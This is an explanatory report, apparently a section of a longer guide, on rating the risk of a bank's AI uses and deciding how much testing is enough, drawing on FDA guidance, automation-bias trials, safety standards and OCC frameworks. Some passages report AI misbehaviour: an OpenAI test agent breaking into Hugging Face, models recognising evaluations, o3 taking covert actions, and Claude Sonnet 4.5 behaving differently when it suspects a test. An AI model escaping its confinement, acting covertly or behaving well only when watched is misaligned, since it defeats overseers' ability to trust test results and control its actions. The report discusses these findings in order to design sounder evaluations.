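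One dispute is over where the burden of proof should fall. Innolitics, which said it would file a comment, wants the FDA to require less evidence before release and more monitoring afterwards, a trade the FDA is already considering. This would let the firm's clients reach the market sooner and at lower cost. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, whose members include device makers and developers of foundation models, doesn't want the FDA to presume that a function is riskier because patients use it. It wants the agency to consider how the output leads to a medical decision, including whether a qualified person reviews the output first. This is a fair way to distinguish a tool that prepares questions for a doctor's appointment from one that tells a patient to change a dose tonight. It would also bring the activity scale closer to model influence.

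The FDA deliberately left open whether it needs new powers, and others disagree about it. In comments after an FDA meeting in November 2024, the device makers' association AdvaMed argued that existing powers were sufficient, while the American College of Radiology called for updated routes to approval (Al-Faruque, 2025, *Stakeholders disagree over FDA's regulatory approach to generative AI*). Lenz thinks the 2026 paper's ideas for evaluation before release fit within existing processes, but a legal analysis on Mondaq concludes that the whole approach would almost certainly need new legislation. This matters for timing because an agency can issue guidance much faster than Congress can pass a law.

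Groups that represent health care providers want technology companies, not doctors, to be responsible for the safety and performance of these devices. Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that these groups think the makers are best equipped to evaluate them. Their argument is persuasive for a doctor who receives a finished product and can't see inside it. But the bank writes the assistant's instructions, connects it to the help pages and decides which customers can use it. Under the FDA's approach, the bank would be closer to the device maker than to the doctor, and would have to test the finished assistant itself.

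## Rating influence and consequence for a general-purpose system

The risk rating determines how thoroughly the bank must test each use. For a camera that checks vials, an assessor can mostly work out the rating from a description of the process. For a general-purpose model, that description can be misleading. Knowing that an employee reviews the output doesn't tell the assessor whether the employee catches most errors or almost none. Nearly every wrong answer may cost the customer only a late fee, while the few exceptions cause most of the harm.

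### When a reviewer lowers the influence

For many uses of a language model, the only other evidence that could lower the model's influence is the judgement of a person who reviews its output. The person's approval justifies a lower influence rating only if they can reach an independent judgement and do so in practice. The reviewer needs information that did not come from the model, enough time and knowledge to use it, and the authority to overrule the model. Even then, reviewers may not use their own judgement, and researchers have studied this most closely in physicians.

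A preprint, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, describes a randomised trial in Pakistan in summer 2025. All 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of AI training, which included evaluating AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, and could consult or ignore recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half the physicians saw unaltered recommendations. For the other half, the researchers planted errors in the recommendations for three cases. Average diagnostic accuracy was 84.9% in the first group and 73.3% in the second. If the two groups did equally well on the three cases without planted errors, the gap on the other three was about 23 percentage points.

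The trial had no group that worked without AI, so it can't distinguish physicians misled by the errors from those who only lacked a good answer from the model. This matters less for rating influence, because the final diagnosis changed with the model's output in either case.

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, had 46 physicians in dermatology each answer 16 questions, first alone. For each question, the physicians then saw an AI assistant's answer with the sources it cited, judged whether the sources supported that answer, and could change their own. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers but changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

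In 48 cases the physician's first answer was right and the assistant's was wrong. When none of the cited sources seemed to support the assistant, physicians kept their right answer 23 times out of 25. When at least one source did seem to support it, they kept their answer only 8 times out of 23. These numbers are small, and the researchers did not assign the convincing citations at random, so harder questions may explain part of the difference. But unlike an employee who opens a finished draft, these physicians had committed to an answer before they saw the assistant's.

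Expertise only partly protects people from accepting wrong suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review, describes an older experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%. The review warns against applying these figures directly to practice, partly because the system was simulated. Still, the bank's staff will probably see many more than ten good drafts in a row before they see a bad one.

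Other trials have found much less deference. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial of AI help for pathologists reading lung samples. The model was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations, and the paper counts only 12 in which a pathologist did worse by adopting an error. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared physicians' notes written with and without a chatbot's help and found no systematic difference. Because that comparison looked for an overall pattern, it could miss a few cases in which the chatbot was wrong and the physician followed it.

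Part of the explanation is probably how easily the reviewer can check the output. A pathologist, for example, can look at the tissue. According to another review, *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, people defer more when an output is harder to verify, and explaining the AI's reasoning doesn't reliably help. This favours the bank's drafted replies, because staff have the account record open and can check a fee or a date against it. A judgement that a pattern of payments "looks like fraud" would be much harder for them to check.

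The study whose participants most resemble the bank's own staff is *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues. In 2023 they asked 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to choose between pairs of applicants for jobs or loans. One group decided alone, a second had advice from an AI that ignored gender and nationality, and a third had advice from an AI that strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told the third group that relying on this AI could lead them to discriminate, but the group followed its advice as often as the second group followed the fair AI's.

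Only a few euros were at stake, so people might take more care over a real loan. But in interviews the participants said they would put their company's interests above their own view of fairness, and they asked for clearer guidance on when to overrule the AI. A bank employee who reviews account freezes would face the same conflict, because a missed fraud may cost the bank money while a wrongful freeze mostly hurts the customer.

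The bank can test its own reviewers much as the trials did, by planting errors in drafts and stopping those drafts before they reach a customer. If staff correct 60 of 100 planted errors, about 40% of such errors would survive review. That rate is a much better measure of the model's influence than the fact that an employee reads every reply. If staff corrected only 10, the influence would be high. The bank should repeat the test without warning, because staff who know about it may read more carefully for a week or two.

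If reviewers miss too many errors, the bank can try to strengthen the review. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial in which 72 physicians worked with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, half of which contained planted errors. One group also saw the model's accuracy on benchmarks and a traffic light for each recommendation. The researchers calculated the traffic light from the ratings of three language models from different families. The group that saw this information scored 7.6 percentage points higher, although the confidence interval ran from 1.4 to 13.9. The bank could copy the traffic light, but should use models unlike the one being checked, because a second copy of the same model is likely to approve many of the same mistakes.

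### A drug maker that relied on an AI agent

After an inspection in October 2025, the FDA sent a warning letter on 2 April 2026 to Purolea Cosmetics Lab, a Michigan company that made homeopathic drugs (FDA, *Purolea Cosmetics Lab*, 2026). The company had used AI agents to write its drug specifications, procedures and production records, and had not reviewed them for accuracy and compliance. The regulations also required it to validate its manufacturing process before distributing products, which it had not done. When the inspectors pointed this out, the company said it hadn't known about the requirement because the AI agent had never told it.

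The FDA had sent AI-related warning letters before this one, but according to Morgan Lewis' *FDA's Warning Letter Suggests Growing Scrutiny of AI Overreliance* (2026), those concerned whether an AI product was itself a medical device. The documents that Purolea's agents wrote governed how the company made its drugs, although writing documents sounds like the office work that the FDA leaves out of its draft guidance. The AI's influence was close to total because nobody at the company knew enough to notice what was missing from the documents.

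The FDA told the company that if it resumes production, an authorised member of its quality unit must review and clear any AI output. This is a sensible minimum, but a signature alone would formally satisfy it. Even someone who read every document closely for mistakes could have missed a requirement that appeared in none of them, so an independent judgement depends on the reviewer knowing what the documents should contain.

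The case is weak evidence about how often this happens in better-run companies. The inspectors also found insects and filth in the building, and the company had released products without testing them for microbes, so it would probably have been in trouble even without AI. But a better-run company could easily make the same mistake. The bank's staff are more likely to notice a wrong fee in a drafted reply than a missing explanation of how to appeal, so the planted errors should include omissions.

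### Influence when the system acts

Rating influence assumes that at some point a person or a procedure weighs the model's output against other evidence. An agent may take 40 steps to resolve one fraud alert, and most of those steps happen without that check. Even if an employee approves the outcome at the end, the agent has already taken the steps by then. Early mistakes also affect later steps. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) warns that when companies build agents into business processes, a wrong judgement can become embedded in a chain of execution, evaluation and re-planning. An agent that mistakes a customer's daughter for a fraudster may search for other payments to her, find several, and treat them as further evidence of fraud.

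The bank can't rate each step separately because it doesn't know which steps the agent will choose, but it can find out what it has permitted the agent to do. The agent has total influence over any action it can take without approval, so the rating has to depend on how much damage the permitted actions could do and whether the bank could undo it.

| Action | Can the bank undo it? | A reasonable permission |
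|---|---|---|
| Read recent payments on the account | Nothing to undo, if the data stay inside the bank | Allow |
| Hold a payment for an hour | Yes, unless the payment was urgent | Allow, with a limit on the number of holds |
| Freeze an account | It can lift the freeze, but the customer may already have missed a rent payment | Require approval, or make the freeze expire |
| Send the customer a message | No, it can only send a correction | Allow fixed wording; require approval for anything else |
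| Send money to another bank | Often not | Give no access |

The freeze shows that reversing an action may not reverse its effects. The speed and number of actions matter too. An agent that can hold one payment can hold 50,000 before anyone arrives at work, and a hold does little harm only if somebody reviews it within an hour. The activity scale in the FDA's device paper comes close to rating permissions, but none of its four levels depends on whether anyone can undo the action.

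If an employee must approve a freeze first, a thief can empty the account while the request waits. For fraud, a short automatic hold followed by a human decision is probably better than either an unreviewed freeze or waiting for approval. The agent still has total influence over the hold, but the hold can do much less harm than a freeze.

### What the rating of a single decision leaves out

The consequence rating applies to one decision at a time. A general-purpose model may be used in millions of decisions, for many organisations at once, and their combined harm can be very different from the harm of a typical decision.

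Suppose the bank's open chat assistant holds 200,000 conversations a month and gives a seriously wrong answer in 0.5% of them. Most customers ignore the answer or find the mistake in time, but one wrong answer in 10 costs the customer $60, and one in 1,000 costs $40,000, perhaps because the customer missed a deadline on a house purchase.

| | Number per year | Total loss per year |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 2,400,000 | |
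| Wrong answers | 12,000 | |
| Customers who lose $60 | 1,200 | $72,000 |
| Customers who lose $40,000 | 12 | $480,000 |

The assistant is right 99.5% of the time, but its mistakes cost customers an expected $552,000 a year, and 12 people bear 87% of that loss. A test of 1,000 conversations would almost certainly include none of those 12. A team that looked at a typical mistake would see a loss of $60 or no loss at all, and would rate the consequence as low.

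The bank should record the expected number of uses next to the consequence rating and ask for more evidence when that number is large, because being wrong about the error rate does more harm as volume grows. The bank believes that the assistant's error rate is 0.5%. If the true rate is 2%, customers receive another 36,000 wrong answers a year, whereas the same misjudgement about a tool with 1,000 uses a year would add 15. One objection is that any popular tool looks dangerous once its mistakes are added up, and that employees make mistakes too. If staff gave wrong answers in 1% of the same conversations, they would produce 24,000 a year, twice as many as the assistant would at 0.5%. That would be a good reason to use the assistant but not to test it less, because the comparison depends on the bank's estimate being right.

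Errors that many deployers share cause a different problem, because they can remove the fallback that made the consequence of an error tolerable. A bank that rates a wrongful freeze will probably assume that the customer can use an account somewhere else for a few days. Suppose a customer has accounts at two banks, and each bank wrongly freezes 1 in 10,000 customers on a given day. If the errors are independent, the chance that she loses both accounts on the same day is 1 in 100 million. If both banks run the same model and it makes the same mistake about her at each, the chance is 1 in 10,000, even though each bank's own error rate is unchanged.

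The same thing can happen inside one bank. If the model doesn't recognise a new type of fraud, it may both rank the alert near the bottom and fail to freeze the account. The bank might have counted these two uses as separate safeguards. It can find out whether they fail together by running the same fraud cases through both, but it can't see how many other banks depend on the model. The provider or a financial supervisor could count them.

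Rare extreme harms are the hardest to rate. The FDA recommends considering severity and probability together, which is reasonable when a harm happens often enough for a company to have records of it. But suppose the chat assistant wrongly tells customers that their deposits have no protection if the bank fails, screenshots spread, and thousands of people withdraw their money in an afternoon. If the team guesses that the chance of this is one in a million, the harm will hardly affect the rating, even though no evidence supports the guess and it could easily be wrong by a factor of 1,000.

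It is safer to list such harms separately and look for a barrier that doesn't rely on the guess. The bank could answer every question about deposit protection with a fixed text that its lawyers have approved. That barrier would need its own test, because the assistant might not recognise every such question. Worst-case thinking also needs a limit, since almost any system that writes text could in theory start a panic. A workable rule is to include an extreme harm if the team can describe each step that leads to it. The provider is mainly responsible for catastrophic risks such as weapons development, and sets capability thresholds for that purpose.

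### When the setting is not what the assessor assumed

A rating also depends on the system being confined as described. The OpenAI agent that broke into Hugging Face in 2026 was under test at the time. An assessor working from a description of the test could reasonably have rated the risk as low, because the agent was not serving customers, its work was meant to stay inside a test environment, and people would check the results before relying on them. These are sound reasons if the environment is closed, but it wasn't, and the harm fell on an organisation that an assessor would have had no reason to consider.

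The mistake was in a fact about the setting, so a more careful choice between "low" and "medium" would not have helped. An assessor should therefore record the facts a rating depends on and who checked them. For the bank's restricted assistant, one such fact is that it has no access to payments. This may have been true when the bank designed the assistant but false after an engineer connected a new tool. To check, an engineer signs in to a safe copy of the system with the assistant's credentials, tries to move money, and confirms that the live system has the same permissions.

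It also helps to rate the use a second time as if the assumption were false. If the restricted assistant could make payments, its risk would move to the top of the grid. The bank therefore needs strong evidence that the assistant lacks this access, perhaps stronger than its evidence that the answers are accurate. A weakness in the setting can also matter more with a better model, which may find a way out that its predecessor did not.

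### Ratings for the bank's four uses

The bank can now fill in the grid, using the same scores from 1 to 5. The restricted version of the chat assistant has its own row because its context of use is different.

| Use | Influence | Consequence | Score | How firm is the rating? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting replies | Medium | Medium | 3 | Provisional until the bank has measured how many errors survive editing |
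| Ranking fraud alerts | High | Medium | 4 | Influence is firm; consequence depends on the size of the payments |
| Freezing accounts | High | High | 5 | Firm |
| Restricted chat assistant | High | Medium | 4 | Provisional |
| Open chat assistant | Unknown | Unknown | None | The bank can't rate it |

The freezes are the easiest to rate. Their influence is high because nobody reviews them, and their consequence is high because a wrongful freeze can leave someone unable to buy food or pay the rent, while a missed one can let a thief take a customer's savings. A bank in the EU may have a legal reason to add a reviewer. As Gaudeul and colleagues note, EU data protection law gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing. Adding a reviewer should lower the influence rating only after a test with planted errors shows that the reviewer rejects wrongful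 freezes.

The fraud alerts have a high influence rating because the model's ranking determines which alerts go unopened. The bank could send every alert above a certain amount to staff regardless of its rank. The ranking would then have no effect on the largest losses, and the medium rating for the remaining alerts would be easier to defend.

The score for the drafted replies could fall to 2 if staff catch nearly all the errors, or rise to 4 if they catch very few. Replies about bereavement or debt may also need a higher consequence rating than replies about card fees.

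The restricted assistant shows customers the passage from the help pages on which its answer relies. The bank should still keep the assistant's influence rating at high until it has tested whether customers notice when the passage doesn't support the answer. Letting customers read the passage ought to reduce the assistant's influence, but the physicians whom Chanda and colleagues studied gave up right answers most often when a source seemed to support the wrong one. Customers also know less about banking terms than those physicians knew about skin disease.

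The open assistant has no defined use, so no such test would settle its rating, and the bank would have to guess both influence and consequence. The bank can still plan for a score of 5, as long as it records the score as a precaution.

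## Deciding how much evidence is enough

The bank scored its automatic account freezes at 5, the top of the grid, so under the FDA's method they need the strongest evidence. The FDA's draft doesn't specify whether that means 500 test cases or 50,000. Other fields set specific requirements for each risk level. Some of these are maximum failure rates, and others are lists of tasks the developers must complete. The lists are easier for an assessor to check, but they are weaker evidence of how often the system will fail.

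### Failure rates and lists of work

IEC 61508 is an international standard for automatic safety systems, such as one that closes a valve when the pressure in a tank gets too high. It has four safety integrity levels (SILs), and each level limits how often the system may fail when it has to act. *SIL Calculations and use of IEC 61508-6* (2024), a set of slides from the 61508 Association, gives the bands below.

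| Level | Chance of failure each time the system has to act | Reduction in risk |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | Between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10 | 10 to 100 times |
| SIL 2 | Between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 | 100 to 1,000 times |
| SIL 3 | Between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 to 10,000 times |
| SIL 4 | Between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 to 100,000 times |

These bands apply to systems that have to act at most once a year. For systems that have to act more often, the standard limits failures per hour. According to Pepperl+Fuchs, a maker of industrial sensors, the SIL 2 limit is one dangerous failure in a million hours. The bank's model checks accounts all day, so the hourly limits would be the closer match.

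Each level is ten times stricter than the one below, which is far more definite than a move from "medium" to "high". But engineers can calculate these rates only for random hardware failures, such as a sticking valve, because they have records of how often those happen. Software fails because of design mistakes rather than wear, and an input that triggers a mistake will cause a failure every time. The International Electrotechnical Commission, which publishes the standard, explains in a presentation that safety integrity covers these systematic failures too (IEC, 2022). The standard addresses them mostly by governing how engineers design and build the system. ABB, an engineering company, lists this "systematic capability" as a condition for reaching a SIL, separate from the failure rate.

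Almost every mistake a language model makes is systematic in this sense. A company that applied IEC 61508 to a language model would therefore find failure rates in the table but no calculation to show that the model meets them.

Aviation relies on prescribed work more openly. DO-178C, the standard for aircraft software, sorts software into five levels by what would happen if it failed. *Ensuring the Compliance of Avionics Software with DO-178C* describes the level as proportionate to the quality assurance that goes into producing the software. Rapita Systems, which sells tools for testing such software, counts the objectives at each level. An objective with independence has to be checked by someone other than the person who did the work.

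| Level | Effect of a failure | Objectives | Of these, with independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | 33 |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | 21 |
| C | Major | 62 | 8 |
| D | Minor | 26 | 5 |
| E | None on safety | 0 | 0 |

Level A has only two more objectives than level B, but 12 more of its objectives need independence. So at the top of the scale, more risk mainly brings more checking by other people. The bank could do the same by having a separate team choose and grade the test cases for its freezes, while letting the team that set up the drafting tool test its own work.

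Rapita also lists a failure rate for each level, which for level A is at most one per billion hours of flight. That rate is a target for the aircraft system, and counting objectives doesn't measure it. Software that meets all 71 has been developed carefully, but how often it will fail remains unknown. Some of the objectives also suit language models badly. At level A, testers have to show that each condition in a program's decisions can change that decision's outcome by itself. A language model's behaviour depends on billions of learned numbers rather than on decisions a programmer wrote, so its code could pass this test even if its answers were terrible.

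### The guidance for banks

In 2011, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued guidance on models for US banks, widely known as SR 11-7. The two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced it on 17 April 2026. The OCC bulletin announcing the change, *Model Risk Management* (2026), also rescinded the OCC's handbook on the subject.

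The Federal Reserve's new *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* makes the rigour of testing "commensurate with model complexity and materiality". Materiality combines a model's *exposure*, meaning how much its output matters to the bank's business, with its *purpose*. Exposure resembles the FDA's model influence but also includes scale, since a bank can measure it by the size of the portfolio the model affects. If a bank judges a model immaterial, it may need only to list the model and monitor its performance. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell counts the emphasis on materiality among the main changes from the 2011 version.

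The guidance contains no failure rates, sample sizes or lists of required tests. It isn't enforceable, and the agencies expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. A footnote excludes generative and agentic AI because they are new and changing quickly. The guidance therefore covers none of the bank's four uses, although it would cover a conventional fraud model doing the same job.

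The OCC partly filled this gap on 4 November 2026 with its *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for bank examiners ("super intelligence" is the US government's new term for AI). Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) reports that the framework sets no expectations for banks and that the OCC does not expect them to use it to assess themselves. Banks will probably still read it closely.

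Crowell & Moring's *OCC’s AI Examiner Framework* (2026) reproduces the four illustrative tiers. Tier 1, "Critical", covers systems that act directly and with some autonomy, with large effects that are hard to reverse. Tier 4, "Low", covers tools that people fully control and that handle no customer or financial data. The bank's freezes are not among the examples, but the closest is releasing a hold placed on suspected fraud, which is in Tier 1. An examiner could treat a freeze more leniently because the bank can lift it, but Tier 2 assumes that someone is watching and can step in, and nobody watches the freezes. Tier 2 includes customer messages initiated by an AI agent, which is probably the best guide to the restricted chat assistant.

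The tiers don't set how many tests the bank must run. According to Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026), the OCC prescribes no scoring formula or fixed controls for each tier. Higher risk may call for more rigorous testing, tighter limits on autonomy, better human oversight and stronger plans for recovering from failures. State agencies, which supervise about 79% of US banks, also have risk tiers. Pape (2026), in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*, reported in September that the agencies' umbrella group had published the questions, documents and tiers that examiners may use.

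The US Defense Department's approach is equally open. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025) requires developers to assess risk but lets them choose the method.

| Scheme | What increases with the risk | Does it measure reliability? |
|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508, hardware | Strictness of the failure rate | Yes |
| IEC 61508, software | Rigour of design and development methods | No, it prescribes work |
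| DO-178C | Number of objectives and of independent checks | No, it prescribes work |
| US model risk guidance, 2026 | Rigour of testing, validation and oversight | Only if the bank sets its own target |
| OCC framework, 2026 | Testing, oversight and limits on autonomy | Only if the bank sets its own target |

The bank will have to choose an acceptable failure rate for each use and then work out how many tests would support that rate, because nothing here gives it a number it can simply adopt.

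### From a failure rate to a number of tests

Suppose the model checks 1,000 accounts a day for signs that a thief has taken them over, and 10 of them are compromised. The other 990 are legitimate, so the model checks about 360,000 legitimate accounts a year. If the bank decides it can tolerate 36 wrongful freezes a year, because it has the staff to correct that many quickly, the acceptable rate is 1 in 10,000 legitimate accounts checked.

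The bank now tests the model on legitimate accounts and finds no wrongful freezes. How much this result shows about the failure rate depends on the number of tests. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance that the model passes one test is 1 − *p*, and the chance that it passes *n* independent tests is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For small *p*, this is close to e^(−*np*), which is about 5% when *np* is 3. So after *n* tests with no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/*n*.

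For a bound of 1 in 10,000, *n* has to be about 30,000. If the true failure rate were 1 in 10,000 or worse, a run of that length with no failures would happen at most 5% of the time. The chance that the model is good enough also depends on what the bank had reason to believe before the test, so it is not necessarily 95%.

At 990 legitimate accounts a day, 30,000 tests take about a month. The bank can run the model in the background, record which accounts it would have frozen, and wait a few weeks to see which customers report fraud. This is quite manageable for a top-rated use.

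A model that is better than the bank requires can still easily fail the test. With a true failure rate of 1 in 20,000, half the rate the bank allows, a model has only a 22% chance of getting through 30,000 tests without a failure. At 1 in 100,000, the chance is 74%. If the bank wants to allow for one failure, it needs about 47,000 tests for the same bound. It has to decide this before it starts, because otherwise it could keep testing until the figures happened to look good. If engineers change the model to fix a failure, the count starts again, because the earlier results came from a model that the bank no longer uses.

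The model can also miss an account that a thief has taken over, and the bank has far fewer cases for testing this kind of failure. At 10 compromised accounts a day, the bank would need a month to collect the 300 tests without a miss that support a bound of 1 in 100 on the miss rate. A bound of 1 in 10,000 would take more than eight years. By then thieves would have changed their methods, and the bank would almost certainly have replaced the model.

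The bank can make the same calculation for its other uses. The volumes and tolerances here are invented, and the freeze counts include only legitimate accounts.

| Use | Number a year | Serious errors the bank would tolerate | Acceptable rate | Clean tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drafted replies, after editing | 100,000 | 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 300 |
| Account freezes | 360,000 | 36 | 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 |
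| Restricted chat assistant | 2,000,000 | 100 | 1 in 20,000 | 60,000 |

The chat assistant has a lower risk score than the freezes but needs twice as many tests because it handles many more cases. The score alone therefore can't determine the amount of evidence. It should influence the third column instead. A bank should tolerate fewer wrongful freezes than clumsy letters, but someone has to choose the figure because no formula provides it.

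The bank could reasonably start from its current performance. If employees wrongly freeze 1 in 1,000 of the legitimate accounts they review, 3,000 tests with no wrongful freezes would be enough to show that the model does better. Requiring 30,000 would keep the worse process in place for longer. The bank might still want the stricter figure eventually, since a model can make the same mistake about many customers before anyone notices.

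### Failures too rare to test for

The number of tests needed grows in proportion to how rare the failure is, and nobody can run enough tests for the rarest failures. Two papers from 1993 describe this problem for software.

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by Butler and Finelli of NASA, considers flight-control software. The target there is the one-in-a-billion failure rate that Rapita pairs with level A. By the rule above, showing that software meets this target would take 3 billion hours of operation without a failure, or about 340,000 years. Running 10,000 copies at once would reduce this to about 34 years.

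Butler and Finelli also examined ways round the problem, such as having separate teams write several versions of a program and taking a vote among their outputs. If each version fails once in 100,000 hours and the failures are independent, two versions should fail together only once in 10 billion hours. But experiments had shown that programs from separate teams tend to fail on the same difficult inputs. Proving that the versions were independent enough would take as much testing as engineers had hoped to avoid.

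Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* by asking what somebody should believe about a program that has run for a time without failing. If the clean run is the only evidence, the program has roughly an even chance of getting through another period of the same length without failing. For the bank, a clean month of 30,000 checks would, on its own, imply about a 50% chance of another clean month. To be nearly sure of the next month, the bank would need either a much longer test or other good reasons to trust the model.

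They considered what those other reasons could be, including the quality of the development process and experience with similar programs. Combining these with test results helps, but they judged that it does not help enough to reach the rates that critical systems need.

The very good safety record of aircraft software is a natural objection to this, because nobody tested those programs for 340,000 years. Prescribed work evidently helps. However, aviation engineers have specified what each program has to do, they change it rarely and carefully, and they can draw on decades of flights. A general-purpose model has no such specification, and its provider may replace it every few months. The aviation record is a good reason to value careful development, but it doesn't justify the same confidence when a bank works through a similar checklist for a general-purpose model.

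The bank's target of 1 in 10,000 for wrongful freezes is far from these extremes, so the bank can show by testing that it meets the target. Testing is less practical for rare disasters. In the earlier example of the open chat assistant, 12 of 2.4 million conversations a year each led to a customer losing $40,000, a rate of 1 in 200,000. To show that these losses were rarer than that, employees would have to grade 600,000 conversations without finding such a loss, which would take 50,000 hours at five minutes per conversation. Testing alone is even less adequate for showing that a model will almost never help someone with a biological weapon.

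### When clean tests mislead

The 3/*n* rule assumes that the tests resemble real use, that failures are independent, that graders recognise failures, and that the model will behave after the test as it did during it. All four assumptions are doubtful for a general-purpose model, and running more tests doesn't help if the assumptions are wrong.

**Representative tests.** Kapusta and colleagues warn that testers may be unable to evaluate a model sufficiently because they can't test every foreseeable use, condition and uncommon scenario. Even a small gap in the tests can matter. Suppose 10% of the legitimate accounts the model will check are of a type missing from the tests, perhaps those of customers who have just moved abroad, and the model wrongly freezes 1 in 100 of them. The overall rate of wrongful freezes would be at least 1 in 1,000, ten times the bound the bank believed it had established.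 Running 300,000 tests on the same types of account would make the bank more confident in the wrong figure without revealing the error.

Fraud also changes, because thieves have a reason to try another method once a model reliably catches one. The bank should reserve its most recent cases for the test and treat the result as evidence only about current methods.

**Independent failures.** A bank can easily produce 30,000 test cases by having a language model write 100 variations of each of 300 real accounts. If the variations of one account tend to pass or fail together, the bank has closer to 300 independent tests, and the bound is closer to 1 in 100. Asking the same question 100 times has the same weakness. It helps show whether the model answers consistently, but adds little evidence about how the model handles untested questions.

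A benchmark, or standard test, has to measure the skill its users claim it measures. For example, a high score in a written exam on banking rules may show that a model can recall the rules, but not that it can notice which rule a worried customer needs. *Measuring What Matters* (Bean et al., 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models and found frequent weaknesses of this sort in what they set out to measure and how they scored it. Only about 16% used statistical tests to compare models.

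The bank could make this mistake with its freezes by using its old fraud rules to decide which test accounts were compromised. The model would then score well by agreeing with the rules, even where they were wrong. Customers' later reports are a better standard, although some customers never notice a small theft. Imperfect grading also weakens the bound. If graders catch only 80% of failures, 30,000 tests with no detected failure support a bound of about 1 in 8,000.

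Crowell & Moring report that, in the OCC's view, anything an AI system does outside its approved purpose may count as a control failure, even if the result looks sensible. If the bank placed business accounts outside the model's context of use and the model froze one that a thief had taken over, the model would fail on this view, even though a grader who checked only whether the takeover was real would mark the freeze as a success.

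### Models that recognise a test

A model may also behave differently because it can tell it is being tested. Needham and colleagues measured this ability in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025). They collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets, some from tests and some from real use, and asked models to estimate how likely each was to be a test. The score is the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen test a higher estimate than a randomly chosen real case, so guessing would score 0.5 and perfect recognition 1. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83, and a group of people scored 0.92. Both people and models recognised tests of agents more easily than chat tests.

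A model that recognises a test may change its behaviour. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence of this. Researchers from OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, trained OpenAI's o3 model not to take covert actions, such as hiding information from its users. Across 26 evaluations, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the model's written reasoning often mentioned that it might be in a test, and further experiments suggested that this awareness made covert actions rarer. The researchers could not rule out that it explained part of the improvement.

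Anthropic had a similar difficulty with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025. In about 13% of the transcripts from an automated audit of its behaviour, the model wrote that it might be in a test. This probably underestimates how often it recognised a test, since it could do so without mentioning it. When researchers suppressed the internal patterns linked to this recognition, misbehaviour increased in some of the tests.

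These measurements all come from 2025, and newer models may well be better at recognising tests. A company that relies on a test of safe behaviour should measure how well the model it uses can recognise tests. The bank could copy Needham's design by mixing 500 real customer conversations with 500 written by its testers and asking the model which are which. A score near 0.5 would be reassuring. A score of 0.9 would mean that the testers' conversations look artificial. That is a problem even if the model never acts on it, because it shows that customers' real questions are different from the testers'.

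The effect on the freezes is probably small, because the test uses real account records in the same form as live ones, and the model has nothing obvious to gain by freezing the wrong accounts. The effect matters much more for an agent with access to the bank's systems, where the bank wants to know whether the agent stays within its permissions when nobody seems to be monitoring it.

### When the evidence can't be had

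The Federal Reserve's guidance allows for cases where a bank urgently needs a model before it has finished validating it. In that case, the bank should explain the model's limitations to the people concerned and consider controls, such as limiting its use or monitoring it more closely. The guidance doesn't cover generative AI, but the advice is sound for the freezes. During the month of background testing, the model could place one-hour holds for employees to review, so the bank could limit the harm while it collects evidence.

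However, validation may never be finished in the usual sense. Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) explains that the OCC recognises that testing a system once may not be enough when its outputs vary or its vendor can change it. Temporary limits could then become permanent, and the bank should plan for that instead of extending a deadline every quarter.

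Sometimes no realistic amount of testing would be enough. The bank can then change the system so that weaker test results are sufficient, which is the idea behind several of the FDA's step 7 remedies. For example, it could allow a freeze only when the model flags a takeover and the account also meets a simple rule, such as a new phone followed by a large payment to a new recipient. If the model and the rule each wrongly flag no more than 1 in 100 legitimate accounts, and their errors are independent, they will both wrongly flag no more than 1 in 10,000. Supporting the two 1-in-100 limits takes about 600 tests without a false flag, compared with 30,000 to support the 1-in-10,000 limit directly.

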